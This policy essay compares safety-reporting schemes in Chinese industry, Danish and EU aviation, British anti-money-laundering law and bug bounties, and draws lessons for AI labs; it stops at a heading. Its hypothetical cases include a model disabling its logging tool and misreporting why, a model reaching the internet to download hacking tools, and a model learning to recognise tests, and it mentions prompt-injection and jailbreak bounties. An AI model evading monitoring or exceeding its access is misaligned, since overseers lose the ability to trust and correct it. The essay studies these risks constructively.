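Chinese officials distinguish an internal report (报告, *baogao*) from a tip-off to the government (举报, *jubao*). Li told *Legal Daily* that the two differ in three ways. Internal reports are open, so colleagues know about the hazard, the repair and the reward, whereas the accused firm usually doesn't know about a tip-off. A firm that receives an internal report acts on its own initiative, but after a tip-off it has to respond to inspectors and perhaps pay a fine. Internal reports are faster, because a tip-off has to pass through several offices before anyone checks it.

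The two channels also pay very differently. Jiangxi gives informants 15% of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000. In July 2026 the ministry published cases of both kinds, which Ifeng reproduced in *群众举报重大事故隐患获奖16万余元* (2026). The four tip-offs earned between 3,750 and 165,000 yuan, while the internal reports earned between 1,000 and 20,000.

The tip-offs and the internal reports differ even more in the hazards they revealed than in the rewards paid. The largest tip-off reward went to someone who revealed that a coal mine had 25% more people working at one tunnel face than the rules allowed. The other three concerned chemicals made without the right licence, an unapproved production line and a shop selling fireworks illegally. All four were things the business had chosen to do. The internal reports were about leaks, thinning boiler pipes and loose rock,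 which no manager wants. The official list of reportable hazards does include managers ordering staff to break safety rules, but none of the 12 cases Tang describes involves a worker contradicting a manager. The ministry picked these examples, and it may prefer positive ones. They are still evidence that paid internal reporting works for faults the employer is glad to hear about, but they provide little evidence about other faults.

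Of the two invented AI cases, the router finding resembles the leaking valve, because the company would probably want to know about it. The logging finding falls somewhere between the leaking valve and the overcrowded mine, because nobody chose the behaviour, but the manager has chosen a launch date that a full report would put at risk.

Li said that internal reporting was meant to overcome firms' unwillingness, workers' worries and regulators' blind spots. *Legal Daily*'s account hardly explains why firms are unwilling, but Li's proposed remedies offer some clues. He said that if inspectors find a hazard that a worker has already reported internally, they should not punish the firm and should send experts to help if necessary. This implies that firms fear fines and that some lack the necessary skills. Sinopec's manager in Jinan addressed cost, calling the rewards "small money" compared with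 an accident. The rewards are small, but firms may also face expensive repairs and stoppages.

### Schemes on paper

When a local government has to show progress, the easiest thing to count is how many firms have adopted a scheme, and firms can adopt one most easily by copying a template. Officials know this. The National Energy Administration warned power companies against short-lived campaigns and told inspectors to correct companies that complied only in form. Shanghai's commission gave its inspectors a similar instruction, and its rule on good grades is meant to distinguish working schemes from those adopted only for show. These warnings don't show how many schemes exist only on paper.

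Counting reports as well as schemes would tempt firms to inflate the number of reports. In 2025 the government extended paid internal reporting to food safety through another national opinion (食安委发〔2025〕4号). The local version from Yunyang county's food and drug safety office, *关于推动建立完善生产经营单位食品安全风险隐患内部报告奖励机制的通知* (2025), includes a ledger with columns for the number of reports, the percentage fixed and the money paid. If officials came to treat a high number as a sign of diligence, a firm could satisfy them by setting each team a quota and logging trivial faults such as loose screws. At 43 yuan a report, this would cost the firm little. British banks and software companies have had trouble with large numbers of low-value reports.

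The rules for tip-offs show more clearly how people might game the rewards. Jiangxi pays only the first named informant, and someone who reports the same fault at several similar businesses in one county within a short time gets a single reward. Informants who fabricate evidence get nothing, and the rules also cover people who induce a violation and then report it. The drafters evidently had professional bounty hunters in mind. An AI lab that paid for alarming model outputs would also have to deal with induced violations, because a tester can often coax a model into misbehaving and then report the result.

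The food scheme improves on the industrial ones in several ways. It covers farms, canteens, delivery firms and online platforms, with deadlines at the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. Workers can use a national online system to report either to their employer or directly to the regulator. Under Yunyang's template, workers who report are promised confidentiality if they ask for it, and firms may not transfer them, dismiss them or cut their pay. The template also excludes rewards for problems within the worker's own duties, which would rule out many of the ministry's showcase payments to industrial staff on routine inspection rounds. In an AI lab, the same exclusion would mean that professional testers had to report but got no reward, which is harsher than the German share factor.

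### What an AI version would lack

The draft regulation would cover a fire risk in the data centre of a Chinese AI company with more than 100 staff. Its definition of a hazard covers unsafe behaviour, equipment, surroundings and management that could lead to a workplace accident. It probably wouldn't cover a model that switches off its logging tool.

Extending the definition would be easier than applying it. A coal miner can count the people at a tunnel face and compare the number with a published limit. AI labs have no such limit, so under a rule like article 18 the company itself would decide whether the three-day deadline had started.

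The promise to spare firms that report and fix a hazard would also be a much weaker incentive for AI labs. It is valuable in China because firms can be fined for a major hazard even before anyone gets hurt, but labs face no such fine where possessing a dangerous model is legal. Fixes to AI models are also harder to confirm. A fitter can replace a valve and test it in an afternoon, but a model that stops disabling its logs in the company's tests may have only become better at recognising the tests.

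The payments would matter little to well-paid staff. Even 20,000 yuan, about $3,000, is far less than the $110,000 that the researcher with valuable shares in the earlier example could expect to lose by reporting. But that amount might be enough for the engineer with the router.

The Chinese system also offers workers few independent allies. The draft regulation requires firms to consult the union when they write their hazard rules, but every legal union in China belongs to a federation led by the Communist Party, which also leads the courts. A worker whose employer suppresses a report can turn to the government, which must investigate. That may be enough when local officials want the hazard fixed, but it is a weaker safeguard when they also want the factory to stay open. A government racing to develop AI could have the same mixed motives about a report that would delay a model. Staff at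 an AI lab would need someone outside both the company and the ministry who could rule that a finding was serious or that a dismissal was retaliation.

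## Aviation in Denmark and Europe: a duty to report, rewarded with immunity

Danish law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics to report safety problems, including ones they caused. The reward is immunity rather than money, meaning the authorities promise not to use a report to punish the person who made it. The European Union later adopted similar rules for civil aviation as a whole. Aviation is a better guide than the published Chinese cases to findings that a person has reason to hide, because workers in those cases mostly reported faults that nobody would blame on them.

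### How publicity cut reporting by half

Danish pilots already reported minor safety problems in the 1990s, but the law did not keep their reports private. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to release the contents of reports. According to *Learning from Incidents* (2007) by Christensen, a director at the authority, airlines then complained, the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority extra information, and reports to the authority fell by half between 1996 and 1998.

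The fall in reports came before Denmark introduced immunity or the new duty to report, so it gives some idea of what publicity does on its own. The evidence is only two yearly totals from one small country. Still, flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe in two years, and the complaints suggest that people reported less because outsiders could read their reports.

Fear of punishment also suppressed reports. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the encyclopedia SKYbrary, draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. He wrote that by 2000 people were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because anyone partly responsible could face sanctions.

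In a Danish parliamentary debate (Folketinget, 2001), one member said that people had been reluctant to report collisions with birds because they feared it would hurt the sale of Copenhagen Airport. Immunity for individuals would not remove that commercial motive.

### The 2001 law

The government explained its reasoning in Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), the bill that became the new law. It wanted to learn about small deviations that usually come to light only if the person involved reports them. A penalty for not reporting would not be enough, because the authority would rarely know when someone had failed to report. The authority believed that reports would rise sufficiently only if the law guaranteed both immunity and confidentiality. Immunity also avoided a human rights problem, since European case law limits a state's power to make people disclose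 their own offences and then punish them for them.

Parliament passed the law unanimously in 2001, according to Christensen. The adopted text, Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), lets the transport minister require reports from licensed staff, companies and their employees, and aircraft owners. Officials who leak a report commit a criminal offence. Immunity covers a list of aviation offences, but only when the problem did not lead to an accident or a serious incident. SKYbrary adds that the person must report within 72 hours, that gross negligence, sabotage and substance abuse are not protected, and that anyone who fails to report can be fined.

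People are protected only by their own reports. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only if she also reports it. The airline SAS asked the minister to spare people who had not known about the duty to report, and the controllers' association asked for immunity for unintentional errors that the duty didn't cover. The minister refused both requests.

Immunity for people who report gives them a reason to do so even if the authority never discovers unreported incidents on its own. Suppose a controller has let two aircraft get too close, the punishment would cost her €10,000, and there is a 20% chance that the pilot will report it. Without immunity, reporting costs her €10,000 and silence costs her €2,000 on average, so she keeps quiet. With immunity, reporting costs her nothing, while silence still costs her €2,000 on average. The effect is much weaker when no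 one else saw the error.

The secrecy rules met more resistance. Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party agreed that pilots should not have to incriminate themselves, but suspected that the bill mainly shielded the industry. She argued that the authority could remove names and dates and still let the public see which company a report concerned. Parliament added a requirement that the authority publish reports about the information it collects. Christensen says the reports were mostly statistics until 2003 and included analysis from 2004 on. The public can use them to follow trends, but not to check on a particular airline.

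Danish law has staff report to the authority, an external body, but at Naviair the reports go first to an internal recipient. The supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. Most investigators still work as controllers, which SKYbrary says adds to their credibility. They give management a reporter's name only if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a lack of competence. If the problem is competence, the employer may retrain the controller or withdraw their certification. Naviair does not regard this as punishment, although a controller who can no longer work might.

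### What the Danish figures counted

Two accounts compare reporting before and after the law. One is *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The other is Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a report for the Dutch parliament that cites Nørbjerg's figures for air traffic control.

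| What was counted | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of operational problems | Index of 100 | Over 175 in the first two years |
| Reported losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year, two years later |
| All air traffic control reports | Losses of separation only | 980 in the first year, 20 of them in the first 24 hours |

The rise from 15 to 40–50 is a fairer comparison than the rise from 15 to 980. The 980 is not comparable with the earlier 15 because it includes minor deviations and technical faults that controllers had not reported before. The increase in pilots' reports may be partly a recovery from an earlier fall. If their reports were still at the 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would return them to only about 88% of the 1996 level. Both sets of figures also come from organisations that ran the system and believed in it.

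The number of reports can rise without any increase in danger, because it depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report. If 50 losses of separation happen every year and the share reported rises from 30% to 90%, the count goes from 15 to 45 with no change in safety. *Keys to Safety Culture* (Werfelman and Paylor, 2007) reports that in British air traffic control, the number of reports per flight handled rose by 10% in a year while the number of serious incidents stayed much the same. The head of safety performance said he would be happy to see reports double.

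The Danish system settled at a steady volume. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, when Denmark had just over 6,000 licence holders, and received an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. About 69% of the 2002 reports came through the pilots' channel and 24% through air traffic control.

Many of the reports concerned aircraft entering a runway without permission. The authority traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign may have made pilots report more at first. The later fall looks more like a real improvement than a drop in reporting, since the overall volume of reports held up, though Christensen offers no comparison group.

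### The EU regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which the EU began applying in 2015, is closer to mandatory internal reporting. Individuals normally report to their own employer, which must run a reporting system and pass the details on to an authority.

The duty falls on the pilot in command, or the next crew member in command if the pilot cannot report. It also covers people who design, build or maintain aircraft under official oversight, sign them off as fit to fly, control air traffic, manage airport safety, service navigation equipment, or handle aircraft on the ground, including fuelling and de-icing. Anyone covered must report within 72 hours of learning of the event. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, so up to six days may pass before an outsider hears of it.

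If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the first report and normally its final one within three months. If the authority considers the employer's response inadequate, it must ensure that the employer does more. This would have helped the AI researcher whose manager played down his finding, because the manager's view would not have been final.

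Employers must appoint people to handle reports independently, and may share names with other staff only when an investigation absolutely requires it. They may not penalise an employee for anything that the employee or a colleague reports. States must generally not prosecute unintentional breaches of the law that they know about only through a report, but national criminal law takes precedence. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. A colleague named in someone else's report is also protected, but should lose that protection if they deliberately broke their own duty to report the event.

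The exception for gross negligence makes the promise uncertain, since someone has to decide afterwards how careless the reporter was. Hudson points out that people who know how an event ended tend to think those involved should have seen it coming. GAIN Working Group E, made up of aviation safety specialists, describes a "substitution test" to counter this. Investigators ask whether another person with similar experience, seeing the events as they unfolded, would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blame is inappropriate.

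### What the official evaluation found

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) counted just over 200,000 reports in the EU's central database for 2015 and 291,458 for 2019, the last year it covered. A forecast based on earlier trends and air traffic predicted a much smaller rise. The accident rate fell over the same period, but it had been falling before the regulation applied, and the Commission drew no firm conclusion about how much the reporting had contributed.

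It could not establish that people were reporting everything they should. Of 71 people and bodies surveyed, 45 thought the system captured all dangerous events. National authorities were more confident than the industry, whose representatives said some events still went unreported. An older mandatory scheme in Britain also missed events that the country's air traffic control provider knew were happening, because they did not meet the official criteria. The provider added a voluntary channel in 2003, which by 2007 supplied about a third of its reports.

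Lack of feedback discouraged people from reporting. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities. Many authorities spent so much time processing reports that they had little time left to analyse them.

The legal protection was also incomplete. The Commission found that 11 member states had not set up the required body to hear complaints from staff who suffered for reporting. At the same industry workshop, only four of 31 participants said they knew of such a body in their country. Removing a reporter's name does not always hide their identity, especially in a small organisation. Even AI labs with thousands of staff would have this problem, because only a handful of people may have used a particular unreleased model in a given week.

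### Prosecutors and courts

The regulation requires aviation authorities to agree with prosecutors and courts on how safety reports may be used. Only seven member states had such an agreement. But the Commission found no sign that anyone was using the central database for purposes other than safety, so the missing agreements had apparently done little direct damage by 2021.

People may stay silent because they could be prosecuted, even if prosecutions are rare. Hudson describes a Dutch law broad enough to make almost any reported danger a possible offence, and a criminal case that followed a 1998 incident involving Delta Air Lines. He recommends that the Netherlands copy Denmark's immunity and have the industry and prosecutors agree in advance on a short list of unacceptable behaviour, such as sabotage, drug use and recklessness. A similar list would suit AI labs, where an engineer might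 otherwise not know whether an investigator would later call her mistake reckless.

Civil lawsuits are a separate risk. The EU regulation lets national law determine third parties' right to sue. A lab that feared lawsuits might discourage staff from describing a danger in writing, even if no prosecutor could use the report.

### Which AI findings immunity would bring out

Some dangerous findings involve a mistake by the person who discovers them. Suppose an engineer builds a test environment that should have no internet access, accidentally leaves a connection open, and finds the next morning that the model used it to download hacking tools. She cannot report what the model did without admitting to the faulty setup. Similarly, an evaluator might skip a check before colleagues start using a new model, and later discover that the model would have failed it. Nobody else may ever find out, as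 with the small deviations in the Danish bill. Immunity would remove the main reason for silence, and the lab would give up almost nothing by granting it.

The substitution test would help decide who deserves immunity. If most evaluators skip the same check when a deadline is close, the schedule is mainly at fault, and the lab needs to know that. Someone who knowingly disabled a monitoring tool to save an hour would have a weaker claim.

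Immunity from punishment for one's own mistakes would do little for the researcher who noticed the three odd sessions in 400, because he had made no mistake. He had more reason to fear annoying a manager who wanted to meet a launch date. The same is true of an employee who learns that a director shortened the safety tests. The rule against penalising people for what they report would help them more, but it is a form of whistleblower protection and depends on someone enforcing it.

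Hudson cites evidence that reporting systems miss problems of this kind. In Trommelen's 1990 study of a petrochemical company, the near misses staff reported involved more faulty equipment and fewer organisational problems or conflicting goals than its actual accidents did. The suggested explanation was that staff reported what they thought the company would fix. An AI lab might similarly receive many reports about badly configured tests and few about launch dates that left no time to test.

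At an AI lab, immunity would also have to come from the employer rather than the state. Denmark could offer it because the state had the power to prosecute pilots and controllers. An AI engineer who misconfigures a test has probably broken no law, but her managers can dismiss her or cut her bonus. The law would have to bind the employer, and that would be hard to enforce because a manager can always give another reason for a poor performance review.

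American air traffic control shows what happens when staff do not trust such promises. In a 2006 survey that Werfelman and Paylor cite, only 9.3% of employees in the government's air traffic organisation said they trusted its management. The controllers' union said its members feared discipline for raising safety concerns. Controllers could also report confidentially to a separate system run by NASA, but they filed only 6% of its reports over six months, partly because pilots far outnumber them. The air traffic organisation's review found that most of the controllers' reports were about pilots' mistakes.

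Immunity may also make people less careful. GAIN Working Group E quotes an American legal commentary that defends punishing negligence because punishment gives people another reason to think before acting. Hudson sees no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful, and says they already hold themselves to high standards. Pilots are also on board, so their mistakes can endanger them. An AI engineer who skips a check faces no such danger, so an AI version of the scheme might need to limit immunity for people who repeat the same mistake.

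Aviation staff also usually know what counts as reportable. The Danish authority gave each of five groups of licence holders its own list of reportable events. The controllers' list includes losses of separation, aircraft on a runway without permission, and failures of radio or radar. Many of these have a measurable threshold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. AI labs have no agreed equivalent of a loss of separation. A lab could easily list some events, such as a model reaching a network it should not, or a test run on the wrong version of a model. It would be much harder to write an entry for a model misreporting why its logging tool had stopped before anyone had seen a model do this. For unlisted hazards, EU aviation law provides a voluntary channel alongside the mandatory one, where staff can report anything they consider a danger.

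## Too many reports: British bank staff and software bug bounties

British bank staff can go to prison for failing to report suspected money laundering, and software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Both the threat of prison and the payments have at times produced more reports than the recipients could examine properly.

### The duty on bank staff

The UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* covers banks and other businesses that money launderers tend to use, such as solicitors who handle house sales. Under section 330, staff who know or suspect that someone is laundering money must report it as soon as practicable. They can tell the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency, or the nominated officer, whom the firm appoints to receive such reports. The nominated officer then decides independently whether to inform the UKFIU.

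An employee who fails to report suspected laundering faces up to five years in prison, according to *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021), an article from the London law firm Kingsley Napley. The Gambling Commission's *Duties and responsibilities under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives the same maximum for a nominated officer who fails to pass on a report. Prosecutions were rare up to 2021, when prosecutors issued guidance that they could charge someone for failing to report even without enough evidence that laundering took place.

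The threshold for reporting is low. *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a review by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, explains that the courts define suspicion as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of laundering. This requires more than vague unease but does not require firm evidence. The money can come from any crime and be of any amount. Staff can also be guilty of failing to report if they suspected nothing but had reasonable grounds to.

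Employees who report to the nominated officer have done their duty, and the risk of prosecution passes to the officer. Sending a doubtful report to the UKFIU means some paperwork for the officer, while dismissing it could put the officer on trial. The officer therefore has little reason to filter out borderline reports, although filtering is much of the job.

Banks also report to protect themselves. Processing a payment that the bank suspects is criminal can be an offence, so the bank can first ask the UKFIU for consent. The bank then holds the payment for up to seven working days, and may go ahead unless the UKFIU refuses. This is a kind of immunity, like the Danish pilots', but it covers something the bank is about to do.

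### What the authorities receive

The number of reports roughly doubled between 2017–18 and 2021–22, then levelled off. The later figures come from The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, Comsure's *NCA wants to lower the bar for reporting STRs* and the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026).

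| Year | All reports to the UKFIU | Requests for consent |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 463,938 | Nearly 23,000 |
| 2021–22 | About 901,000 (the record) | Over 83,000 |
| 2024–25 | 866,616 | 57,666 |

Banks file about 85% of the total. The figures exclude reports that staff made to a nominated officer who then dismissed them, so we can't tell from them how much the internal step filters out.

To check the quality of the reports, the Law Commission read 536 requests for consent, covering five full days of submissions, and 100 ordinary reports chosen at random. In 15% of the requests and 13% of the ordinary reports, the text didn't show a suspicion that met the legal test. Only about 53% of the requests and 32% of the ordinary reports gave objective grounds for the suspicion.

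The reviewers could not ask the police which reports had been useful. A badly written report can also hide a real suspicion, so the 15% is only a rough guide to the amount of defensive reporting. But about 85% of the reports did meet the test. The law requires reports even on thin evidence, so teaching staff to apply it correctly would remove only a small share of the reports.

The Law Commission blamed defensive reporting on the low threshold for reporting, personal criminal liability, confusion about the rules and fear of criticism from regulators. International assessors complained in 2018 that reports were poor and that many sectors outside banking reported very little, so a severe penalty evidently does not guarantee that everyone it covers will report.

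Two former detectives and a criminologist, Mike Levi, warned the Law Commission against cutting the number of reports. They said some reports had produced excellent results, but the authorities had failed to tell the banks about them. Even a poor report may contain a name or phone number that helps a later investigation, and the UKFIU keeps reports on a searchable database for six years.

The amount of money stopped through consent requests partly supports their case. It rose from £52 million in 2017–18 to a record £383 million in 2024–25, while the number of requests grew about two and a half times. Part of the rise is probably due to a power to freeze bank accounts that came into use only in early 2018. The 2024–25 requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, or about one for every 28 requests.

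### Reforms since 2019

The UK government's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) rejected a review of whether to demand reasonable grounds for every suspicion, and a legal duty on ministers to issue guidance. Instead, the government let banks make more small payments from suspect accounts without asking for consent. It raised the threshold for these payments from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023, and a law passed that October added further exemptions. The government also introduced a new online reporting system and regular feedback events for firms.

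Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, requests for consent fell by about 30%, while total reports fell by only 4%. The exemptions applied to requests for consent, so they are a plausible cause of the larger fall. A fixed sum is also easier for a nervous employee to apply than a definition of suspicion. An AI lab could list results that nobody needs to report, such as a known harmless error in a particular test.

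The number of reports is still a problem. Kathryn Westmore of the security think tank RUSI, whom Comsure quotes, calls it "entirely overwhelming" for law enforcement. When the Home Office asked in 2026 how to improve the system, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2026) began its list with better feedback to the firms that file reports.

### The crying-wolf model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) explains how more reports can leave the authorities with less useful information. In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer for an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious or probably innocent. It then decides whether to report the transfer, which also has a cost. The government sees only whether a report arrived, not how worried the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers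 laundering that the bank didn't report, but there is no fine for a false alarm.

Once the bank has monitored a transfer, it reports when

chance that the transfer is laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine

is greater than the cost of reporting.

Suppose a report takes £40 of staff time, an innocent-looking transfer has a 1% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 10% chance of uncovering any laundering. If the fine for not reporting it is £10,000, staying silent costs the bank £10 on average, so it doesn't report. Raising the fine to £100,000 raises that average to £100, so the bank reports a transfer it thinks is 99% likely to be innocent.

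If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. At a moderate level, provided that reporting costs enough relative to monitoring, the bank monitors and reports only suspicious transfers. If the fine is too high, the bank reports every transfer, so the reports no longer distinguish suspicious transfers from the rest. The government then catches no more laundering than if the bank hadn't monitored at all.

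A reviewer with limited time faces the same problem. Suppose a safety officer at an AI lab can properly examine 100 reports a month. Staff notice 1,000 unusual results a month, 10 of which are dangerous. The officer cannot tell from the forms which reports matter, so when more than 100 arrive, the officer picks at random.

| Penalty for silence | Reports | Dangerous findings among them | Share examined | Dangerous findings caught, on average |
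|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Heavier | 400 | 9 | 25% | 2.25 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The severe penalty gets every dangerous finding reported, but the officer catches only one. The officer would have done as well by picking 100 of the 1,000 odd results at random, without any reports.

Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, which raises the chance of catching an unreported case, so the same fine gives the bank a stronger incentive to report. An AI regulator that responded to a new danger with both tougher audits and larger penalties for failing to report could likewise prompt too many reports.

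The American evidence fits the model loosely. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks kept filing more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. These national trends have several possible causes, including changes in what prosecutors chose to pursue after the September 2001 attacks. The argument also depends on estimates that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, and such estimates are uncertain because the crime is hidden.

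Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from inspectors seems to have made the banks look harder for suspicious transactions as well as worry more. This is stronger evidence than the American trends, though it concerns inspections, not larger fines.

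The model's most pessimistic result depends on each report being only a yes or no. British reports contain text, so an official can sort them before reading them closely. If sorting put 7 of the 10 dangerous findings among the first 100 reports that the safety officer read, the severe penalty would do nearly as well as the mild one. But sorting works only if reporters are candid about how worried they are, and someone who fears prison has a reason to mark everything as urgent.

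### Paying outsiders for security flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws. The company publishes which products the offer covers and usually pays more for severe flaws. It might pay thousands of dollars for a flaw that lets an attacker take over any account and nothing for one that reveals a software version. If several people report the same flaw, normally only the first gets paid. Companies usually exclude their own employees, who could plant a flaw or pass one to a friend to report.

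AI companies now run bounties for safety problems too. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which opened in March 2026, accepts problems that pose a real risk of harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. One example is hidden text on a web page that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak their data. OpenAI's safety and security teams jointly sort the reports and can move them between this scheme and the older security bounty. The security bounty had paid for 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, or about 11 a month.

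Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) are outside the new scheme, particularly if they have no clear effect on safety. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a guide from a technology consultancy, lists rewards of up to $100,000 but says the exact amounts depend on the programme's rules.

OpenAI pays for one sort of jailbreak separately. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants looked for a single prompt that would make the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The first to succeed could win $25,000, and there were smaller discretionary awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Entries are fairly easy to judge, because a prompt either gets all five answers or doesn't. But the contest can only find failures that OpenAI already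 thought to test for.

Other companies have set similar limits. In 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. Google's AI bounty, which opened that October, pays for attacks that make its products leak data or take unauthorised actions, but not for jailbreaks. All these schemes rely on people who have access to the system being tested, so they miss models that only a lab's staff use.

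### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team, mostly volunteers, maintains it. From 2019 its bounty paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began to send in reports written by AI tools, with convincing descriptions of flaws that did not exist. In 2025 fewer than 5% of reports proved to be real, compared with over 15% in earlier years. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending junk.

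AI writing tools were so damaging because they cut the time needed to write a report without similarly cutting the time needed to check one. Suppose a worthless report has a 1% chance of fooling someone into paying $1,000, so it is worth an average of $10 to the sender. If writing it takes an afternoon, few people will bother. If an AI tool writes it in a minute, sending hundreds makes business sense. If three maintainers each spend an hour on every report, they spend a combined 20 hours to find one real flaw when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are.

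curl still accepts security reports, without paying for them. It moved them to another website, found that this worked badly, and returned to its old bounty platform, HackerOne, in March. By the spring, Stenberg was describing a different problem. The junk had mostly stopped, but a flood of good reports, largely found with AI, was taking up hours of his day. Removing the money may have helped, but AI tools were also improving quickly, so it is hard to say how much. The new flood also shows that accurate reports can overwhelm a recipient too.

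### How staff at an AI lab could game a reward

AI lab staff could produce reports with even less effort than the people who report bugs to curl, because they have the models and the computing power. An evaluator could run 10,000 sessions overnight with prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, then file the worst 50. Each transcript would be genuine, but many might show the same weakness, and some might show only that a model will role-play a villain when asked. If the lab paid for each transcript, it would reward the evaluator for splitting one finding into 50. Paying once for each underlying cause would remove that incentive, though someone would have to work out which transcripts share a cause.

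Staff could also create problems to collect the reward for reporting them. An engineer could leave a known fault in a model's training setup, wait for the model to learn a bad habit, and then report it. Bug bounties avoid this by excluding employees, but internal rewards are meant for them. A lab could refuse to pay people for reporting problems in their own work while still promising them immunity. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet would then have no reason to hide it or to do it again for money.

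People who handle reports can also profit from other people's findings. In 2022, HackerOne dismissed an employee who had read researchers' confidential reports and submitted the same flaws to customers under another name to collect rewards. Whoever receives and sorts reports at an AI lab would have the same opportunity, so that person should not be eligible for rewards on any report made through the system.

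Delay is harder to spot than fabrication. Suppose a lab pays $5,000 for a fault reported while ten researchers use the model, but $50,000 once the model is on sale, because the fault is then more serious. Someone who finds it early gains on average by waiting, as long as the chance that a colleague reports it first is below 90%. The lab could base the payment on how serious the fault would be after release, whenever the report arrives. A legal duty to report, which bounty hunters don't have, also helps, because the lab's logs may show when the employee first opened the transcript, and a long unexplained gap before the report would be a breach.

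### Remedies and their record

Companies and bounty platforms mainly rely on triage, a quick first check that discards obvious junk and sends the rest to the right specialist. Triage has kept large bounties running, but it needs paid staff. curl had none to spare, and the UKFIU told the Law Commission that it had to ask for more information in an estimated 12% of consent cases. A frontier developer could afford a triage team and could use AI to group similar reports. The team would still need to read a sample of the reports the AI discarded, especially those about a model related to that AI.

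HackerOne also gives researchers reputation scores, which rise with valid reports and fall with invalid ones, and lets companies limit reports from people with poor records. This did not save curl's bounty, partly because anyone can open a new account. Scores should work better inside a lab, where nobody can easily get a second identity. But they could silence the engineer with the router, who might make one report in her career, or a cautious researcher whose first two worries proved unfounded.

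A refundable deposit makes junk reports unprofitable without much affecting careful reporters. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and a rejected one forfeits a $50 deposit. Someone whose report has a 1% chance of success loses about $40 on average, while a careful reporter with a 40% chance still expects to gain $370. Takáts similarly proposed charging banks a fee for every report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, but ended bounty payments instead. Charging employees to perform a legal duty would be hard to defend. A detailed form takes their time instead of their money, and gives the recipient more information to work with.

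Paying only after the company has reproduced the problem suits ordinary software better than AI models, because in ordinary software the same input usually triggers the same flaw. Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026), a guide from a digital agency, gives OpenAI's threshold as reproduction in 50% of attempts. The model that switched off its logging tool did so in 3 of 400 sessions (0.75%), so a report of it would not qualify. Yet a model that hides its actions at that rate could do so many times a day in heavy use.

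Even if a lab required seeing the behaviour only once more, it might have to run hundreds of sessions. If the behaviour occurs in 0.75% of sessions, the lab has a 31% chance of seeing it again in 50 more sessions, and needs about 400 for a 95% chance. A lab that stopped after 50 would usually reject a sound report, and might conclude that the researcher had exaggerated.

The rule against paying for duplicates also needs changing for AI labs. A second report of the same flaw adds little in a bounty program, but in the logging case the second team's sighting would have revealed a pattern. Under the usual rule, that team would get nothing for reporting it, and both teams would have a reason to hide early suspicions from each other. A smaller payment for each independent sighting would avoid this, as long as colleagues could not collect it by copying each other's transcripts.

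## The US securities whistleblower programme: what paying for outside reports does to inside ones

The United States pays people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. The SEC runs the programme, which the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, created in 2010. Reporting is voluntary and the rewards are for external reports, but the programme matters for internal reporting because employers feared that staff would skip the company's own channels and go straight to the SEC.

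### How the programme pays

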